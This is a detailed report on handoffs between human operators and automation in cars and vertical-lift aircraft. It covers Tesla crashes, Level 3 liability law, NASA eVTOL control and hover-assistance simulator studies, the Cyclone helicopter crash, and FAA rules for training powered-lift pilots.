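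Much less is known about a death on Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California, on 22 October 2026. At about 2:35 a.m., a Tesla travelling at about 70 mph struck a 71-year-old man who was crossing on foot. The driver told the highway patrol that Full Self-Driving was on. Officers who reviewed the dashcam video said the car braked and steered left before hitting him, and that at least one other vehicle then hit him, according to *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla in Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026).

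As of 5 November, the highway patrol had not published the car's data or assigned fault, according to IT之家's *特斯拉美国FSD再陷致命事故* (2026). The published account does not establish whether the driver or the software braked, or whether an alert driver could have avoided the man.

### Whether partial automation lowers crash rates

Crash investigations show how handoffs fail, but not how often they fail. Over a decade, NHTSA opened 46 special investigations into crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, and more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal, according to Fortune (2026). Estimating risk from these numbers would require knowing how far comparable cars drove with and without the automation. The crash count is also unreliable. The NTSB found that manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes and how many they report, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

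Insurers can compare cars that have a system with similar cars that lack it. In 2024 studies of Nissan and BMW cars, the IIHS and its sister organisation for insurance data found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that other safety features prevented. The institute's president described partial automation as a convenience, like heated seats, rather than a safety feature. Earlier IIHS research found that automatic emergency braking, by contrast, roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle ahead.

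These studies could easily miss a modest benefit or harm, because insurers know which equipment a car has but usually not whether it was on. Suppose drivers use the automation for 20% of their distance and it prevents 30% of the crashes they would otherwise have over that distance. If the risk per kilometre is the same everywhere, total crashes fall by only 6%. They fall even less if drivers mostly use it on motorways, where crashes are rarer. The studies also covered older systems than those now on sale.

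Manufacturers have better data on when their systems are on, but they choose what to publish. Barmann reports that two American senators urged NHTSA in June 2026 not to rely on Tesla's "hand-picked metrics". A fair comparison would match roads, weather, drivers and the age of the cars. It would also count a crash against the system even if the driver took control one second before impact, because otherwise a failed takeover could count as a manual-driving crash.

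### Why carmakers disagree about Level 3

One response to poor supervision is to build cars that need less of it. Mercedes began selling its Level 3 Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. Both have since dropped Level 3 from their updated flagship saloons, at least for now, because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to provide. A Level 3 car needs extra sensors, plus backup steering and brakes that keep working while an inattentive driver prepares to take over.

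Buyers got rather little for the roughly €6,000 that each system cost. BMW's worked only up to 60 km/h. Mercedes' initially had the same limit but later reached 95 km/h in Germany. A driver who met suitable traffic for half an hour a week would pay almost €58 for each hour of use over four years. A Level 2 system costs less, works on many more roads and leaves the responsibility with the driver. Switching to Level 2 therefore makes sense for the manufacturer, but it is more doubtful for safety, because the driver may have to take over with no warning instead of ten seconds' notice.

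General Motors, by contrast, announced in October 2025 that drivers of the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ would be able to take their eyes off the road on motorways. It plans to build on Super Cruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, and to combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. GM said that customers had driven 700 million miles with Super Cruise without a crash attributed to the technology. That record is encouraging, but it comes from drivers who were supposed to be watching the road. It does not show how they will respond after reading email for half an hour, and "attributed to the technology" may exclude crashes in which a driver failed to take over.

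China's government gave two Level 3 models conditional approval in December 2025, one for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other for roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Ji Xuehong, who heads an automotive research centre at North China University of Technology, told Beijing Business Today that the new standard gives manufacturers clear guidance, and expected Level 3 cars to reach large-scale use by 2027. Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, expected the standard to end exaggerated advertising and force weaker companies out.

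The disagreement is partly about timing. European carmakers sold the first systems when the permitted speeds and roads were too limited for them to be very useful, whereas GM expects better sensors and broader coverage to make an eyes-off system attractive. Others would skip Level 3 and go straight to driverless vehicles such as robotaxis, which never need a passenger to take over. The case for Level 3 is strongest if the car can reliably stop by itself, but that ability also reduces the need to keep a driver in reserve.

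### Who is liable during a takeover

At Level 2, traffic law generally treats the person as the driver throughout, but a civil court can divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash in 2019. The driver was using Autopilot while pressing the accelerator, and had bent down to look for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

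At Level 3, responsibility changes during the journey. German law lets the driver look away, but requires them to resume control without delay when the car signals them to or when the automation obviously cannot handle the situation. The car's keeper is normally liable to victims whether the person or the automation was driving, so victims' compensation does not depend on exactly when the handoff happened. The keeper's insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the system was defective.

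Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, divides responsibility more clearly. While an approved system is driving, the person behind the wheel is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a company is responsible for it. After a takeover request, the immunity lasts for a set transition period. When that period ends, the law treats the person as the driver even if they have not responded.

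Both approaches shift legal responsibility at a single moment, but drivers regain their attention gradually, which can take 15 seconds or more after a takeover. Someone who takes the wheel three seconds into a ten-second budget may therefore become legally responsible long before they are fully attentive, while someone who waits until the ninth second stays protected for longer. A law could remove this incentive to delay by giving prompt drivers a short grace period for errors caused by the handoff itself.

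Any such rule needs a reliable record of who was in control. Regulation 157 requires cars to log when the automation was on, when it requested a takeover and when the driver responded. The United States has no equivalent requirement for Level 2 cars, and the NTSB wants NHTSA to introduce one that covers driver alerts and system faults. For now, investigators rely on whatever the manufacturer chose to record. Ford's cars, for example, did not store the speed limit the system had detected.

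## How control passes between pilot and computer in vertical-lift aircraft

A car's data log can show whether the driver or the automation was steering at a given moment, but in an aircraft with indirect flight control this is often unclear, because the pilot and the computer both fly it from take-off to landing. The balance of control between them shifts when the computer changes what a stick movement commands, which happens more than once on an ordinary approach.

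### From wing to rotors on one approach

NASA studies these shifts with a simulated "lift-plus-cruise" aircraft, which has a wing, eight rotors for vertical lift and a rear propeller for forward thrust. According to Kaneshige, Lombaerts and colleagues in *Simplified Vehicle Control Concept for a Lift Plus Cruise eVTOL Vehicle*, it weighs 6,000 pounds, can reach 120 knots, and would stall at about 80 knots without lift from the eight rotors.

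Suppose the aircraft arrives at 100 knots, with the wing carrying all the weight, the lifting rotors stopped, and the ailerons, elevator and rudder steering. At 90 knots the computer restarts the rotors to work alongside these surfaces. The aircraft then descends at 70 knots, the speed Feary, Kaneshige and colleagues chose for a 6-degree approach in *An Examination of Powered-Lift Aircraft Operations in Urban Areas*. Near the landing pad it starts to slow by 2.5 knots a second. At 30 knots the rotors take over the manoeuvring, and below 10 knots over the ground a separate hover mode can engage.

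Slowing from 70 knots to a stop takes 28 seconds and about 500 metres. Feary and colleagues call this deceleration aggressive by the standards of today's vertical landings, but it saves energy because the wing supports the aircraft for longer.

During those 28 seconds, the effect of raising the nose changes. In forward flight it mainly makes the aircraft climb, and near the hover it mainly makes it slow down. A pilot who controlled the nose directly would have to change technique partway through the approach. Indirect flight control makes this unnecessary in NASA's design, but some of the stick commands still change when the hover mode engages:

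| Movement | On the approach | In hover mode |
|---|---|---|
| Right stick forward or back | Flight-path angle or vertical speed | Vertical speed |
| Right stick sideways | Bank angle | Sideways speed over the ground |
| Right stick twisted | Sideslip | How fast the nose turns |
| Left stick forward or back | Acceleration or deceleration | Forward or backward speed over the ground |

The change is clearest when the pilot lets go of the left stick. The aircraft holds its speed if it is flying at 12 knots, but stops if it is in hover mode at 8 knots. Both responses are sensible, but a pilot who has lost track of the mode could expect the wrong one a few metres above a rooftop.

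The aircraft is also slower to respond near hover, when it needs the most precise control. A helicopter tilts quickly because its blades change their angle during each rotation. According to Kaneshige and colleagues, designs that steer by varying the thrust of whole rotors typically respond much more slowly.

### Conventional, unified and EZ-Fly controls

Designers can reduce the number of changes a pilot has to remember. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues set out three control schemes in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*. Each entry in the table is ordered from hover to faster flight.

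| What the pilot controls | Conventional lift-plus-cruise | Unified | EZ-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Vertical speed, then flight path | Vertical speed, then flight path | Vertical speed throughout |
| Forward motion | Speed, then nose angle, then how fast the nose pitches | Speed, then acceleration, with the speed held on release | Change from the set speed throughout |
| Sideways motion or turning | Sideways speed, then bank angle, then roll rate | Sideways speed, then bank angle, then roll rate | Turn rate throughout |
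| Direction of the nose or sideslip | How fast the nose turns, then sideslip | How fast the nose turns, then sideslip | Sideways speed throughout |

The unified scheme has nearly as many changes as the conventional one, but each hand keeps the same purpose, with one control always governing height and another always governing speed. With conventional controls, the forward command becomes a command to pitch the nose, which affects both height and speed. EZ-Fly keeps all four commands the same at every speed, so pilots have the least to remember, but the computer has to do more to turn stick inputs into rotor commands.

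Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment developed unified control in the 1970s and 1980s, and researchers first tested it on a modified Harrier jump jet, the VAAC Harrier. Engineers later adapted it for the F-35B fighter. NASA's Langley centre developed E-Z Fly in the 1990s to make light aeroplanes easy to fly, even for novices. In The Air Current, a writer who has tried ground-speed control in F-35 and Joby simulators says it "feels like magic". The F-35B shows that unified controls can work in service, but finding out how many mode errors they prevent would require comparing pilots using different controls in the same aircraft.

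NASA tested related schemes in a large moving simulator in 2022, with six test pilots and 102 runs. In *Evaluation of Novel eVTOL Aircraft Automation Concepts*, Feary, Kaneshige and colleagues describe one scheme similar to unified control and another with commands like EZ-Fly's. In a third, more automated scheme, the pilot moved a target point on a map, and the aircraft flew there and held position.

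Although the third scheme was the easiest to describe, it was not the easiest to fly because the extra layer of software delayed the aircraft's response. Pilots tended to overshoot the target and then overcorrect, so the aircraft swung back and forth around it. A display that predicted the stopping point raised performance in the precision hover to an adequate standard, which some pilots said they could not meet without it. But pilots must look away from the landing pad and other aircraft to read the map display.

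No control scheme could overcome the aircraft's physical limits. In a 17-knot crosswind, an aircraft must point partly into the wind to stay on course, then line up with its path before landing. During this last step, the rudder lost effectiveness as the aircraft slowed, and the rotors were slow to compensate. One pilot who met the desired standard said he wasn't sure how he had done it and doubted he could repeat it. Training and software can do little about this, although operators could set a lower wind limit.

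### What hover assistance improved

NASA's next study kept the controls much the same and varied how much help the computer gave in coming to a stop. Lombaerts, Shish and colleagues (2025), in *Simulator Evaluations of Assistive Hover Automation Concepts*, report the results for 11 pilots, six of them test pilots. All had at least 1,000 flying hours and a job that involved evaluating powered-lift aircraft. They trained for one day in a fixed simulator and flew the test in the moving one. There were three levels of assistance:

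- **Basic:** the pilot slowed the aircraft by hand, and the hover mode engaged below 10 knots.
- **Automatic deceleration:** the computer slowed the aircraft by 2.5 knots a second and lined up its nose. The map showed where it would stop, though wind could shift that point.
- **Automatic hover point:** the computer also adjusted the deceleration to stop over a point fixed to the ground, which the pilot could move.

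Pilots flew approaches at 6 and 12 degrees, in calm air or in 17-knot winds with 5-knot gusts. Feary and colleagues' earlier description of the method gives 10 knots for the tailwind. Some approaches began in cloud, and pilots could not see the landing area until they were 250 feet above the ground. The researchers set a "desired" limit and a looser "adequate" limit for each measure. For example, the desired limit for hovering before touchdown was 15 seconds and the adequate limit was 30.

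| Measure | Basic | Automatic deceleration | Automatic hover point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target | A few extreme misses in tailwinds | A few extreme misses in tailwinds | Generally the smallest |
| Overshoot of the landing area | Beyond the 20-foot limit in some conditions | Within 20 feet | Within 10 feet, apart from a few outliers |
| Hover time on final approach | Over 30 s in a significant share of runs | 15 to 30 s in about half the runs | Never over 30 s |
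| Keeping to the right height | No clear difference | No clear difference | No major improvement |

The pilots who stopped accurately with basic assistance typically took longer, apparently because they slowed down early. The automatic hover point let them stop accurately without the extra time. It also meant they hardly used the speed control near the end of the approach. The assistance did not help with height, and interviews afterwards suggested that differences in height-keeping came from each pilot's technique.

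Lombaerts and colleagues say that the group is too small for a full statistical analysis, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Part of the gain in accuracy came from a feature that locked the hover point onto the landing pad if the pilot selected a point close enough to it. This feature needs the pad's position in advance, so a pilot making an emergency landing in a car park would have to place the point by eye.

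On the hardest approaches, when pilots came out of cloud on a 12-degree path with a tailwind, at least half of them exceeded the comfort limit for braking at every level of assistance because they had so little time to slow down.

Ten of the 11 pilots preferred the automatic hover point, and one wanted the same features in every helicopter. But the more automated versions needed more information on the cockpit displays, and Lombaerts and colleagues warn that this could make pilots less aware of nearby traffic when they are busy. Most participants thought the designs could be acceptable for flight tests, but not yet for flights with ordinary operational pilots.

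The study may also understate how often pilots make wrong control movements out of habit from flying other aircraft. One day of training cannot erase these habits, so the researchers told pilots to report any such error and then let them fly the approach again. Pilots asked to repeat about 1% of approaches. If habit caused all of these requests, each followed a wrong movement serious enough that an experienced evaluator wanted another try, which an air-taxi pilot 50 feet above a roof would not get.

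### When the aircraft drops back to a simpler mode

NASA's results came from hover assistance that always worked, but real systems need a fallback for when a sensor fails or the satellite navigation signal is lost. In this fallback, called a mode reversion, the aircraft switches to simpler controls that don't need the missing information, and some of the work returns to the pilot within a fraction of a second.

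Horn, Lee and colleagues, in *Piloted Simulation Evaluation of Augmented Control Modes and Mode Reversions*, tested this with a simulated five-passenger lift-plus-cruise aircraft. The results come from one experimental test pilot, who rated each flight from 1 to 10 on the Cooper–Harper scale. Lower ratings mean the aircraft is easier to fly precisely. Ratings of 1 to 3 are satisfactory, 4 to 6 indicate faults worth correcting, and 7 or higher indicate major deficiencies.

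In the first task, the pilot had to move to a marked spot and hover there in a 15-knot crosswind. In the assisted mode, the stick commanded speed over the ground, and the rating was 3. On another run, the simulator operator switched the aircraft to its baseline mode about 20 seconds into the approach without telling the pilot, so the stick now commanded an angle of tilt. The rating worsened to 5, although the pilot still met every desired standard except the time to stabilise.

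The aircraft sped up after the switch because the stick was still off-centre. Suppose the pilot is holding it to one side to move at a steady 6 knots, and after the switch the same position commands a 5-degree tilt beyond what is needed to hold against the wind. The sideways acceleration is then

$$a = g\tan 5^\circ \approx 0.86\ \text{m/s}^2$$

or about 1.7 knots every second. If the pilot does nothing for five seconds, the speed more than doubles, to about 14 knots. A pilot who had not touched the stick would therefore have made no mistake in the old mode, and a growing one in the new mode.

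In the second task, the pilot flew an approach to a heliport using three versions of unified control. The pilot had a right-hand stick and a left-hand lever, as in a helicopter. For the failure cases, the pilot also graded the initial upset and the recovery on a scale from A to H, where A to D counted as minor.

| Version | Rating when working | Rating after reversion | Upset | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
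| 1. Lever for height, stick for speed | 4 | 5 | D | C |
| 2. Stick for height, lever for speed | 5 and 7 | 7 | A | D |
| 3. As version 1, with the nose also helping to control speed | 3 | None given | C or D | C |

Flying the whole approach in the baseline mode received a rating of 5. With version 1, the reversion therefore left the pilot no worse off than having no assistance. With version 2, it left the pilot worse off, but the pilot had already found version 2 confusing when it worked and sometimes mixed up the two controls.

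The design that reverts to the baseline mode most smoothly can be harder to recover afterwards, so the size of the jolt is not enough to choose between designs. With version 2, the pilot was pushing the stick forward to descend, and in the baseline mode that input commanded roughly the nose angle the aircraft already had. The switch was smooth, but recovery was harder than with version 3 because the lever now controlled height and the pilot had to swap what each hand was doing. With version 3, the pilot was pulling the stick back to slow down, which in the baseline mode commanded the nose to rise. The aircraft pitched up sharply, but the lever still controlled height, and the pilot noted that an unplanned climb is at least in the safe direction.

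Horn and colleagues note that the pilot's preferences may reflect past flying experience, since helicopter pilots are used to controlling height with a lever and aeroplane pilots with a stick. Version 3 was the best when it worked, but there is no handling rating for it after a reversion. The pilot was a professional evaluator who had been flying the baseline mode in the same series of tests. An air-taxi pilot might not have flown that mode for months, and would probably find the same reversion harder.

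### What a pilot can rescue

Unlike a mode reversion, some failures leave the pilot without working controls. An aircraft that balances on several rotors is unstable in the hover, so software called the inner loop keeps it level by continually adjusting the thrust of each rotor. Neogi and colleagues write that if this software failed catastrophically in an eight-rotor aircraft, it is unclear what, if anything, a pilot could do. Training would not help, because nobody can balance eight rotors by hand.

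Pilots don't need to step in after some hardware failures, as long as the inner loop keeps working. *Flying Qualities Analysis and Piloted Simulation Testing of a Lift+Cruise Vehicle*, by Altamirano, Matt and colleagues, describes an experiment by Wechner and colleagues in which single motors failed during simulated manoeuvres. The failures hardly affected handling in the hover because the flight controls compensated for them. But this compensation can also hide a failure from the pilot, who might then attempt a landing in gusty wind with less thrust in reserve, unless the display clearly shows that a motor has stopped.

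Neogi and colleagues also warn about mismatches between authority and responsibility, in which one party carries out a task and another answers for the result. With an automatic hover point, the computer decides how hard to brake, but the pilot remains responsible for the landing and so has to monitor the braking as an extra task. A safety assessment should count on the pilot to deal with a fault only if the pilot has enough time to respond, understands the situation and has kept the necessary skill.

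*The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL* (2026), a study from the Chinese eVTOL manufacturer Aerofugia, argues for relying on a human pilot. It uses fault trees, which combine the probabilities of individual failures to estimate how often they lead to a catastrophe. Under its assumptions, a catastrophic failure is less likely with a pilot than with full autonomy. The study describes the pilot as a "compensatory safety mechanism" that helps keep the aircraft within its safety target.

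A simplified version of the calculation shows why the two positions matter to each other. Let $f$ be the rate of dangerous faults per flight hour, $c$ the share of them that a pilot can do something about, and $q$ the chance that the pilot fails to deal with one of those. The rate of catastrophes is then

$$P = f\,[(1-c) + c\,q]$$

Suppose there is one dangerous fault per million hours and the pilot fails to deal with one in a hundred of the faults they can influence. If the pilot can influence every fault, the result is one catastrophe per 100 million hours, which is the limit the study cites. If the pilot can do nothing about 1% of the faults, the rate almost doubles. If the pilot can do nothing about half of them, the rate is about 50 times the limit. Better training lowers the pilot's failure rate, $q$, but it cannot make up for a low $c$, the share of faults the pilot can influence.

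The two sources mostly address different dangers. The Aerofugia study largely concerns unpredictable low-altitude traffic, such as drones that do not cooperate with air-traffic systems. In its simulation of random encounters with drones, about 0.18% ended in a collision, but in many others the aircraft came within 100 to 200 metres of the drone. A pilot who sees a drone in time can steer away, so $c$ may be fairly high for these encounters, but it is close to zero for a failed inner loop. Some emergencies that a pilot can influence still leave very little time to act. The study cites helicopter research in which the pilot had only 1.0 to 1.5 seconds to react to a loss of power at low altitude.

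Aerofugia also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since keeping a pilot would, according to the study, make early aircraft simpler and easier to certify. But support for keeping pilots also comes from outside the manufacturers. Neogi and colleagues cite an American review of major incidents in which pilots had prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in more than 45% of those cases, no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. So in roughly a quarter of the incidents, pilots had to deal with an equipment fault without written instructions. Because the review covers only successes, it cannot show how often pilots fail in such cases, but it does show that removing pilots would remove a safeguard that designers had not planned.

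Safety assessors still lack an agreed way to test their assumptions about pilots. After the 737 MAX crashes, aviation authorities asked two SAE International committees to address the problem, and a subcommittee has begun drafting guidance. New control schemes make the problem more urgent because they have no service record from which to estimate how pilots will respond.

### The Cyclone crash

The Canadian Cyclone helicopter that crashed on 29 April 2020 had working controls, but its crew were overriding a flight director that was still engaged. It was returning to the frigate HMCS Fredericton in the Ionian Sea after a surveillance flight, with four crew and two passengers. According to the Government of Canada, it flew past the ship's left side from stern to bow and turned left to set up its approach. It began its final turn behind the ship.

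Crews called this tight turn of about 180 degrees a "return to target". AVweb's *Canadian Military Wants S-92 Software Changes After Fatal Crash* describes it as aggressive but common, yet investigators found no written procedure for it. Canadian Aviator reports that the pilot overrode the flight director for about 20 seconds, and that the flight director would try to regain control after any override that was more than momentary.

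The accident report uses the term "command accumulation bias" for the software effect that kept the pilots from correcting the helicopter's pitch. The word "accumulation" matters, because it distinguishes this conflict from the fixed sharing of a steering wheel. As a simplified illustration with invented numbers, suppose the flight director adds one degree of nose-down command for every second that the pilot overrides it. After $t$ seconds, the pitch angle that reaches the controls is

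$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pilot}} - t$$

A pilot who asks for 15 degrees nose-up three seconds into an override gets 12, and may not notice. After 20 seconds, the same request produces 5 degrees nose-down. The real software was more complicated, but an error that builds up this way would explain how crews could routinely override the flight director without discovering the danger. Short overrides would have felt normal, so crews would have come to believe the practice was safe.

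AVweb's *Fly-By-Wire Helicopter, Military Pilot Had 'Conflict' Before Fatal Crash* reports that nobody had tested this series of pilot inputs during the system's development. A general rule to disengage the flight director before manoeuvring by hand would probably still have prevented the conflict, even if nobody knew about the software effect. Such a rule works only if crews follow it and notice when the flight director is on. The investigators therefore recommended changing the software to make the active mode more obvious and revising the manuals' advice on using automation. The Government of Canada also set out a review of whether the Cyclone needs to fly such complex turns.

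The helicopters returned to service after pilots were trained on the conditions to avoid and the military amended the flight manuals. This was the fastest remedy available, but it relies on a busy pilot remembering that training during a low turn over the sea. A military source told the Canadian Press that the armed forces also wanted the accumulation effect removed from the software, but with care to understand what else the change might affect.

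## How pilots are trained and licensed for powered-lift aircraft

The Canadian military could retrain its Cyclone crews because it already had qualified pilots, instructors and aircraft. Civil powered-lift aviation is starting with very few of any of these. In January 2024 the United States had about 905 licensed powered-lift pilots and 447 instructors, all qualified through military flying. Civilians could not qualify by the normal route because there was no certified civil powered-lift aircraft to learn in.

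The FAA's *Integration of Powered-Lift* (2024) set out an initial way to train and license powered-lift pilots. Some of its changes are permanent, but most of the special routes to a licence end in January 2035, according to eCFR's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 120* (2024). The FAA's *Powered Lift Part 194 SFAR Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that the rule applies only to aircraft with a pilot on board.

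### A separate rating for every aircraft

A pilot qualified on one small twin-engine aeroplane can usually fly others, because the controls and the main dangers are much the same. To fly a large aircraft, a pilot needs a type rating, which is earned through training and a test on that model. The FAA now requires a type rating for every powered-lift aircraft, however small, on top of a general powered-lift rating. Pilots who carry paying passengers also need an instrument rating, which qualifies them to fly in cloud.

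The reason is that skills may not carry over from one design to another. For example, the military V-22 Osprey and the civil AW609 both tilt their rotors, but they differ in how their controls are laid out, what those controls do and how the software keeps the aircraft within its limits. The FAA may group similar aircraft together once it has seen more of them in service.

Manufacturers and operators mostly wanted fewer requirements than the FAA proposed. NBAA (2023), an American business-aviation association, asked for a type rating without the general powered-lift rating. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) recommends much the same for pilots who already fly aeroplanes or helicopters. GAMA, the manufacturers' association, objected in its *Comments to FAA Proposal for the Integration of Powered-Lift* (2023) that the FAA was copying a system in which pilots first learn in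 simple aircraft, even though no simple powered-lift trainer existed. The FAA replied that a type-rating test alone would leave out some of the basics a pilot new to the category needs.

Joby, an American air-taxi manufacturer, argued that a general rating could even be dangerous. A pilot might earn it in an aircraft with aeroplane-like controls, then enter cloud in one with helicopter-like controls and apply the wrong habits. The FAA answered that the second aircraft would need its own type rating. This addresses the licensing problem, but the pilot will still have the old habits after the test, and they are most likely to return during a sudden fault.

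Pilots also have to get most of their training for automation failures during the type rating. For each new aircraft, an FAA board assesses whether the manufacturer's proposed training will enable pilots to fly it safely. The training programme for that aircraft therefore largely determines which mode reversions a pilot practises and how often.

With FAA authorisation, examiners may skip a test task that the aircraft cannot perform, and pilots then need no training in it. The FAA uses stalls as an example. Omitting stall training does no harm if the wing and rotors make a stall physically impossible. But if only the software prevents stalls, a reversion to a simpler control mode could remove that protection and leave the pilot facing a stall for the first time. The FAA can avoid this by refusing to waive any task that becomes possible in a simpler mode.

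Co-pilots need less training than captains. On flights within the United States, a co-pilot generally needs the powered-lift rating but no type rating. They must study the aircraft's normal and emergency procedures, make three take-offs and landings, and practise flying with a failed engine and working as a crew. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, told the FAA that this training was not enough. The S-92A's first officer saw the descent but left the controls alone, which shows why a co-pilot must be ready to take over. But most air taxis will carry only one pilot, so the dispute mainly concerns larger aircraft.

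### The first pilots and their instructors

Pilots normally build up experience in steps, with an instructor who is already qualified on that kind of aircraft. The FAA lets manufacturers' pilots teach the first group. These "instructor pilots" develop the training course while the aircraft is still experimental and do not need an FAA instructor's certificate. They train test pilots, FAA staff and the first instructors from flying schools, training centres and air-taxi operators. Those instructors then train everyone else.

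This is a sensible way to begin, since nobody else knows the aircraft, but the first courses will reflect what the manufacturer believes about its own automation. Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS affected both the design of the 737 MAX and the training for it. A manufacturer's pilots could pass on similar assumptions to a generation of instructors, although the FAA's test pilots and inspectors take the same course and may notice them.

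The temporary routes are open only to people who already hold a commercial licence and an instrument rating for aeroplanes or helicopters. The main concession, set out in the eCFR, is that they need 35 hours in command of a powered-lift aircraft instead of the usual 50, and up to 15 of the 35 can be in an advanced simulator. The FAA also shortened some of the long navigation flights because many of the new aircraft cannot fly that far, according to its *Pilot Training and Certification for Powered-Lift Operations* (2024).

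Two manufacturers questioned whether hours were the right measure. Archer wanted to count part of the experience in complete flights, and Lilium wanted pilots to demonstrate specific skills. SAE International also favoured judging competence, and told the FAA that European countries already do so. The FAA declined, partly because airlines count flights only for pilots who are already qualified on the aircraft.

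The manufacturers have a point about handoffs. A trainee who flies 20 hours in one-hour flights makes 20 flights and 40 changes between rotor and wing lift. A trainee who flies the same hours in 20-minute flights makes 60 flights and 120 changes. The second trainee gets three times as much practice at the most demanding part of the flight, but both log 20 hours. Neither the hours nor the number of changes shows whether a trainee has ever dealt with a reversion during a change.

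### Training with a single set of controls

When a student makes a dangerous mistake, the instructor can normally take over at once using a second set of controls. American rules have required dual controls for flying lessons since 1938, with a few exceptions. Some of the new aircraft have only one set of controls, and a few have only one pilot's seat. NBAA and its co-signatories said that such aircraft could not meet the requirement in the FAA's original proposal. The final rule offers three alternatives to that requirement.

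| Route | What replaces the second set of controls | Can the instructor take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control | One control that both people can reach instantly from their seats | Yes |
| Simulator first | Simulator training and a check, then flights with an instructor watching, then solo flying | Only in the simulator |
| Special permission | Future technology, such as a remote link to the controls | Yes, if the trainer can prove it |

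The first route changes the least, but it adds a small handoff because the instructor has to get the student to let go of the only control. European guidance cited by the FAA is stricter. For instrument training in aeroplanes, it accepts dual controls or a central stick but advises against controls that swing from one side to the other, whereas the FAA accepts a swing-over control if the instructor can reach it instantly. In its comments to the FAA, the European regulator EASA said only that training aircraft need primary controls within easy reach of both people.

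The simulator route is the most novel. It is meant for aircraft built with a single pilot's seat, and works in stages:

1. The trainee completes ground school and passes a knowledge check.
2. They train for at least 35 hours in a full flight simulator of a high standard, and pass a check covering everything the three ratings require.
3. An instructor flies the real aircraft through all the manoeuvres while the trainee watches.
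4. The trainee flies the same manoeuvres while the instructor watches and talks.
5. The trainee flies alone for 20 hours, twice the usual minimum.
6. After the final test, which has to take place at least partly in the simulator, most trainees fly another 10 hours with a qualified pilot observing. Until then they cannot carry passengers.

In the fourth stage, the instructor can see the controls clearly but cannot reach them. The FAA acknowledges this and relies on the trainee's earlier flying experience and the simulator check to make it acceptable. Those safeguards may well be enough for ordinary mistakes, since a commercial pilot has at least 150 hours in helicopters or 190 to 250 in aeroplanes, but they are less reassuring for a control failure. If the aircraft drops to a simpler mode on that flight, the trainee will be flying it for the first time, and the instructor, the only person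 on board who has flown it before, can only give advice.

The value of this training then depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the failure. Engineers can check a simulator's normal handling against thousands of test flights, but they have far fewer recordings of real reversions, especially close to the ground. The simulator could therefore be least accurate in the situation where the trainee most needs it. But it is the only safe place to practise many failures, and a second set of controls would not help if the instructor had never practised them either.

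Several companies pointed out that the American military trains F-35 pilots without a two-seat version of the aircraft. The FAA did not think the comparison was close. Military aircraft do not have to meet civil safety standards, the armed forces accept different risks and have more money for simulators, and their pilots have usually qualified on another aircraft first. The FAA still borrowed much of the military method.

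The third route allows for new technology. Companies suggested letting instructors supervise from the ground with cameras and eye tracking, and one individual suggested letting the automation take over when a student gets into trouble. Lilium argued that software which prevents stalls and excessive control movements makes dual controls unnecessary. The FAA found that nobody had yet shown such technology to be reliable enough. An applicant must prove that the instructor can act immediately and take full control, and the FAA can withdraw its permission at any time.

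It was right not to accept Lilium's argument as it stood. Software can protect a student from a clumsy movement, but an instructor also protects the student from faulty software. If the same computer flies the aircraft and replaces the instructor, a single fault can remove both protections.

### What the learning studies tested

Experiments on how quickly people learn to fly these aircraft could help show how much training is enough, but most have tested normal flying. The American research company Aptima ran a programme with 83 participants and two simulated aircraft, one more automated than the other. The programme compared experienced pilots with new ones, and helicopter pilots with aeroplane pilots. A study at Cranfield University in England tested people who had never flown an aircraft.

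Such experiments can measure how soon someone can take off, change to winged flight and land when everything works, but they provide little evidence about whether the same person could take over after a failure. Performance in normal flight may not predict performance after a failure, because the automation hides what a beginner has not learned.

A more useful experiment would train two groups until they flew equally well with full assistance, then give one group extra practice in the basic control mode. Some weeks later, the assistance would fail without warning during an approach, and the researchers would compare how many people in each group landed safely. Landman and colleagues tested airline pilots in roughly this way, though soon after practice, and found a difference that average reaction times would not have shown.

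NASA faced the training problem on a small scale before its hover-assistance experiments, because its evaluation pilots came from different backgrounds and some might never have hovered an aircraft. They had to learn to hover, move across to a landing point, and slow down from winged flight without wasting energy in a long hover. They also had to learn when to switch the assistance on, how to monitor it, and how to correct for wind or degraded performance.

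The 11 experienced evaluators in the later experiment completed the tests after one day of practice, but this does not show that one day would be enough for an ordinary pilot.

### Training capacity in late 2026

The FAA has not yet certified an eVTOL, so nobody bought an air-taxi ticket in 2026. Uber's air-taxi division expected services to begin in 2023, and Joby, which bought the division, then aimed for 2024. Manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and 2026. AIN reports that a federal programme to fly new aircraft before certification now covers eight projects in 28 states, and that the FAA will use the results to write further rules.

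Training is held up for the same reason. Kenneth Swartz, a consultant who has followed the industry from the start, said in Halldale's *eVTOL Training* in September 2026 that the main issue was the lack of aircraft and instructors. Companies had delivered a few training devices and opened some schools, but it was unclear how many pilots had begun training for commercial service.

Even with the simulator route, scarce aircraft limit the supply of pilots. Each trainee needs 20 hours flying alone and usually 10 more under observation. If the two flights with an instructor take an hour each, the total is 32 hours of flight time. An aircraft that flew 800 training hours a year could qualify only about 25 pilots, and a company with few aircraft would have to choose between training and carrying passengers.

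Joby is further along than most. More than 1,000 students have taken its ground-school programme, although that prepares people to fly ordinary aeroplanes. The simulator company CAE has built a training device for Joby's air taxi, but the device does not move and belongs to a different class from the full flight simulators that the single-seat route requires. All of Joby's pilots were still test pilots in September.

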